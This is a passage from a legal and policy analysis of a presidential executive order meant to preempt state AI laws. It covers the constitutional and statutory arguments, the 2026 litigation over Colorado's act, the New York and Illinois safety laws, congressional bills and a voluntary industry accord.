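The First Amendment argument is stronger, at least against some disclosure laws. The amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak, and the outcome often depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. An article in Lawfare describes three levels of review. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going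 further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on advertising, covers some requirements to disclose plain facts.

The administration's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. An AI company could similarly object that a state was forcing it to give an opinion on a contested subject, such as how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe.

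By contrast, in a later ruling in March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to suspend AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). An extract from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) shows that he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on the First Amendment, but did not find that it was likely to, as a suspension required. The company appealed, and the Knight Institute filed a brief in the appeal in July, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

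A law requiring a company to disclose facts about a dataset is easier to defend as consumer information than one requiring it to disclose its judgments about hate speech. Other AI disclosure laws will fall between the two.

### Conditions on federal money

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because the condition was clear and related to safe travel. Congress had written that condition into a statute. The president's order asks agencies to add a funding condition, and they need authority from Congress to do that.

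The BEAD statute gives states money for broadband access according to a formula. To connect this with AI, section 5 requires Commerce to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband projects and the AI services that use fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, and the link is thin, since requiring a company to publish a safety document does not make it harder to lay cable in a rural county.

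States had also just won a similar case. The Department of Transportation had tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement, and in November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful. It found that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. A legal expert in Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) thought states would probably also win if they sued over the AI order.

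But the BEAD statute gives the administration some unusual protection. It exempts the program's decisions from the federal law under which courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. It also limits courts, in suits brought under the BEAD statute, largely to correcting corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that those limits don't cover claims that Commerce exceeded its powers, but Bullock described that exception as narrow. He concluded that nobody knew whether the administration could lawfully withhold the money.

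The order denies the funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so states lose none of them if the law allows no such denial.

The rules for other grants vary by statute. Some statutes let an agency choose recipients for almost any reason, while others list the criteria. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. Bullock thought the funding provisions were the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. A poor rural state may need the money more than California does, so the pressure could be greatest on Republican states that Trump did not single out.

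### What the FCC and FTC can do

The FCC's authority comes mainly from the Communications Act, which covers telephone, broadcasting and related services. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act applied to AI. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed, even though he firmly supports preemption. Recent Supreme Court decisions make success harder still, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect Congress to clearly authorize major new powers.

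In the administration's defense, section 6 calls only for the FCC to consider "whether" to adopt a standard. The FCC can lawfully consider that question and conclude that it lacks the power to adopt one. It could also prepare a standard for Congress to enact.

The FTC has a better starting point, because the law against deceptive business practices already applies to AI companies. The administration argues that people expect an AI system to aim for accuracy. If a state requires a company to change an accurate answer, it argues, the company must either disobey the state or deceive its customers, so federal law should prevail. In a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Sacks wrote, "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI." The FTC set out a version of this argument in a proposed policy statement in July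 2026, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

The theory works only if the state law requires deception. Colorado's 2024 act banned only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact and did not require companies to give false answers. A company could also avoid deceiving people by telling them how it adjusted a result. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as systems steered toward "undisclosed objectives", which suggests that disclosure might often remove the conflict.

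It is also unclear what a "truthful output" is when a model predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Its prediction may repeat errors in old data. The State Attorneys General (2026) who opposed the FTC's proposal said it wrongly assumed that AI outputs were "inherently neutral and reliable". The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which outputs were accurate enough.

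A policy statement normally cannot preempt state law. The FTC or a company would have to persuade a court to accept the theory. Bullock knew of no case in which the agency had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

### How the order could reach SB 53

California has passed more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The state's SB 53 is an obvious candidate for challenge. It mainly requires AI developers to publish a safety framework and model reports, and to report critical safety incidents to a state office.

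Under section 4, the Commerce Department could list SB 53 as an onerous law or as an unconstitutional disclosure requirement. The listing would not change what a company had to do, so a developer that failed to file a required incident report the next day could still face a state penalty.

The Task Force could then sue California under section 3. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a referral from Commerce as a necessary first step, but the order's wording allows the Task Force to sue over laws Commerce has not listed. A judge could dismiss the case for lack of standing. If the case went ahead, the Commerce Clause claim would probably fail under *Ross*, because SB 53 does not favor Californian companies, and several of the largest developers it covers are based in California.

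The First Amendment claim would have a better chance, especially against the requirement that a company publish a framework explaining how it judges catastrophic risk. A court might see that framework as closer to the reports in *X Corp.* than to a summary of training data. A private accident report to the state looks more like ordinary regulation. A judge could therefore block the publication requirement and keep the accident-reporting requirement. SB 53's whistleblower protections would not depend on either.

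Under section 5, California could lose broadband money if SB 53 is listed as onerous. An agency could also offer the state a different grant in return for a promise not to enforce the law. California could refuse and keep enforcing SB 53, or sue over the condition. Section 5 would stop enforcement only if the state accepted the condition.

Section 6 most directly targets laws like SB 53. If the FCC adopted its own reporting standard and declared that it overrode California's, companies could use the federal standard as a defense against state penalties. California would ask a court to strike down the federal standard because the FCC lacked the authority to adopt it, and the state would probably win. Section 7 hardly applies, because SB 53 does not require a model to change its answers.

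That leaves the bill requested in section 8, in which the advisers could propose to preempt all of SB 53's reporting duties, since none of the named exemptions clearly covers the law. If Congress passed such a bill, California would have few grounds to challenge it, because Congress can regulate a national AI market under its commerce power.

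## What followed in Congress, the courts and the states in 2026

The Justice Department was the only agency to carry out its part of the December order on time, creating the AI Litigation Task Force a day before the deadline. The Commerce Department and the FTC missed their deadlines, and Commerce's delay also held up the FCC. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom pointed this out in a June 22 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026).

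### What agencies did with the order

| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Still missing on June 22 |
| Notice on BEAD money | March 11 | Still missing on June 22; wider guidance on the money overdue on September 30 |
| FTC statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Proposed version on July 1 |
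| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list on June 22 |
| Draft bill to preempt state laws | None | Four-page framework on March 20, without bill text |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had not published its list. Jung wrote the same in June, and searches in early December found no sign of it. Some websites nevertheless say that Commerce published it on March 11.

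The list matters most because the broadband penalty and the FCC's proceeding both depend on it. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the following weeks and months. The delay may be due entirely to the difficulty of writing a new kind of policy in 90 days that will survive in court. But it also helps the administration, because a state can hardly sue over a list that does not exist, while its legislators still have to guess whether their bill would be on it.

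The broadband money has also been slow. Arielle Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD. She told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September NTIA said it would direct some of the remaining money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. It added that more guidance on non-deployment money would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of the month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were pressing Lutnick for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

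This delay affects states whether or not they regulate AI, so it puts no special pressure on California or Colorado. Once NTIA spends money on new connections, the administration can no longer threaten to withhold that money over a state's AI laws.

The FTC published its proposed statement 16 weeks late, after a 2-0 vote, and took comments until July 31. The FTC said in its announcement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is standard preemption law, and the dispute is over whether any such conflict exists. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the proposal, though part of a campaign to reduce AI regulation, sets out a fairly aggressive theory of how the FTC itself could regulate AI models.

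White House staff also pressured states directly. Axios reported that they were calling legislators in Republican states to get bills they disliked changed, and described the result as "whack-a-mole" in place of a federal policy. Such calls need no statutory authority, and states cannot challenge them in court. In February, the White House told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and the bill died.

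### The Colorado lawsuit

Musk's xAI sued Colorado in federal court on April 9 to block the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect on June 30. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This appeared to be the federal government's first attempt since the December order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

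The department argued that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. It did not rely on either of the grounds the order names, interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, divides the claim into two parts: that the act compelled AI developers to discriminate, and that it allowed them to discriminate for the sake of diversity.

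The first part concerns unintentional effects, such as a hiring model that rejects women more often than men though nobody designed it to. The Justice Department objected to making companies prevent such "unintentional disparate impact" because, it argued, a company can even out the results only by taking sex or race into account.

That doesn't always follow. A company might narrow the gap and still treat every applicant alike by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job. Federal employment law has also long held employers liable for some unintentional disparities, so if Colorado's duty is unconstitutional, the federal one may be too. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that possibility in 2009, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

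The second part concerns an exemption in the act, which did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity. Such provisions have been easier to attack since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. Colorado could still answer that a state does not itself discriminate when it declines to punish a private company's choice.

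The Justice Department may have chosen an equal protection argument because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join certain equal protection cases that others have started, which helps with standing. Jung noted that the department had relied on xAI to sue and would have more difficulty suing alone. Cooper and colleagues thought the intervention could encourage other private challenges. A company that wants to challenge a state law now has some reason to expect federal help.

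Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the act on the day the Justice Department intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung called this the Task Force's first win. It was a win in that nobody had to comply with the act, but the state had already agreed to a pause, and the court had not ruled the act unconstitutional. Axios asked the department whether the case was part of the Task Force's work and got no immediate answer.

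### Why Colorado replaced its act

In May, Colorado replaced the 2024 act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the required impact assessments. It keeps the idea that people should know when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, and should be able to get an explanation and a human review if the decision goes against them.

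Federal pressure may have influenced Colorado's legislature, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The legislature acted within weeks of the federal intervention, and the December order had singled out Colorado's act by name. Legislators could reasonably expect years of litigation against a well-funded company and the federal government if they left the act alone.

But Colorado had been trying to change the act for much longer. Legislators postponed it in August 2025, before the order, and a working group convened by Governor Polis proposed a replacement in March 2026, before xAI sued. Proskauer attributed the lawsuit partly to growing concern that legislators might not finish these changes in time. Legislators also had their own deadline, because the session ended in mid-May. Federal pressure probably strengthened those who wanted a weaker law and may have hurried the vote, but it is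 unlikely to be the main reason Colorado gave up an act its governor had doubted since he signed it.

Colorado narrowed its AI law, but the administration still objected. In its July proposal, the FTC criticized the revised law for giving companies an incentive to suppress accuracy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026).

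Courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws, so they may never fully resolve the equal protection argument unless someone raises it against SB 26-189 or another state's law.

### New York and Illinois

Other states were less cautious. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

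New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump signed his order. She had negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's SB 53. From January 1, 2027, AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

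Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, whom Trump had insulted at the December signing, signed SB 315 in July. It resembles the New York and California laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

A developer can probably comply with this "patchwork" by writing one safety framework and adapting it slightly for each of the three states, because the later laws borrow so much from California's. That is a far smaller burden than three unrelated systems, but the differences still matter. California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows three, so in practice a company will plan for New York's deadline. Illinois also requires an audit that the other two do not. Each new law has been a little stricter in some respect, which fits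 Trump's warning about the most restrictive state.

The order did not stop New York or Illinois, whose governors had little to lose by defying Trump. Utah's bill suggests that pressure works better on Republican legislators, who have more reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House. The order may also have deterred legislators from introducing bills at all, but that is much harder to measure.

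### The March framework

In a four-page document on March 20, the administration asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted by Jung. The document described those laws more specifically than the order had. Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

Under the framework, states could not regulate how companies develop AI. They could not unduly burden people who use AI to do something that would be legal without it, and they could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws, including fraud and child-protection laws. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and could set rules for their own use of AI.

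The ban on regulating development would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The effect on child safety laws is less clear. A general ban on child sexual abuse material would survive, even for AI-generated images, but a law written specifically for chatbots might not, because it is not a general law. Senator Blackburn had rejected the 2025 compromise over much the same problem.

The framework also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's promise in November 2025 of "one approving body, not 50". If Congress followed the framework, no federal body would be responsible for approving models, and existing agencies would deal with AI in their own fields.

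### The bills in Congress

Blackburn had published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that month. It would preempt state laws that conflicted with it, and she said she wanted "to solve the patchwork of state laws". This was consistent with her position in 2025.

House Democrats instead proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order. Senators Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Maria Cantwell proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, the main office for federal work on AI. Jung thought their bill would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state law by implication. That seems unlikely, because the bill directs the office to help develop voluntary practices, and courts do not normally hold that voluntary advice preempts binding state law.

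On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt at a compromise. The bill would preempt state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development", but only for three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer, distribute and use AI products.

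Obernolte and Trahan's draft thus treats state rules on developing a model differently from rules on using one. This addresses Trump's complaint about the strictest state fairly well, since that complaint is most convincing for rules on development. The draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 and similar laws, but it would leave most of Colorado's rules on automated decisions in force, even though Colorado's was the only state AI law the December order named. The draft does not address Trump's complaint about "woke AI", which would require a different bill.

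The draft drew criticism from several sides. A safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of the commission's leaders, denounced all efforts to preempt the states. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted any preemption "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in favor of the states. The industry had seemed more united on preemption in 2025.

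By September, members of both parties were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect a quick result. Members had already introduced dozens of bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as "elusive" while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

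In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Democrats such as Cantwell and Trahan already support a national standard, and they will have more say in what it requires. Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, so he and the Democrats would have to agree on its contents. His speeches have mostly left those open. Congress is less likely to repeal the December order, because Trump would almost certainly veto the repeal.

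### What Trump said in 2026

Trump seems to have said much less about state AI laws in 2026 than he did in late 2025. The framework, the lawsuit and the FTC proposal came from his officials. When Trump himself spoke about regulating AI in September, he discussed guardrails in general.

After technology leaders called for more caution, Trump answered that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". A week later he rejected "globalist" control of AI, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026), but that remark concerned other countries and international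 bodies.

These remarks are consistent with his case against state laws, and in one way they go further, since someone who wants no new guardrails presumably doesn't want them from California either. But they weaken his case for a federal standard. In July 2025 he had said he wanted "smart" regulation, but now he wanted to rely on a smart president instead. A president's judgment does not preempt state law and lasts only as long as his term. This left members of Congress who were asking what would replace the state laws with even less of an answer than before.

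### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord on reviewing AI systems. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord would include internal and external reviews. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

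This was a real change for Trump, who had dismissed new guardrails earlier that month and then endorsed some, though they are voluntary for companies. The change concerned federal oversight, and there is no good evidence that he became more willing to let states regulate. His administration could even use the accord against state rules by arguing that they only duplicate a national arrangement.

States can reply equally well that the accord endorses some of what they had already put into law. Illinois required outside audits two months before Trump announced them, and California had required large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks since January. The main difference is that a state can fine a company for breaking its law, while a company that abandons a voluntary commitment risks mostly embarrassment and the president's anger.

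The accord also does not change companies' obligations under state law, because a voluntary agreement is not federal law and cannot preempt state law. A large developer that signed it must still report critical safety incidents to California and, from January 1, to New York.
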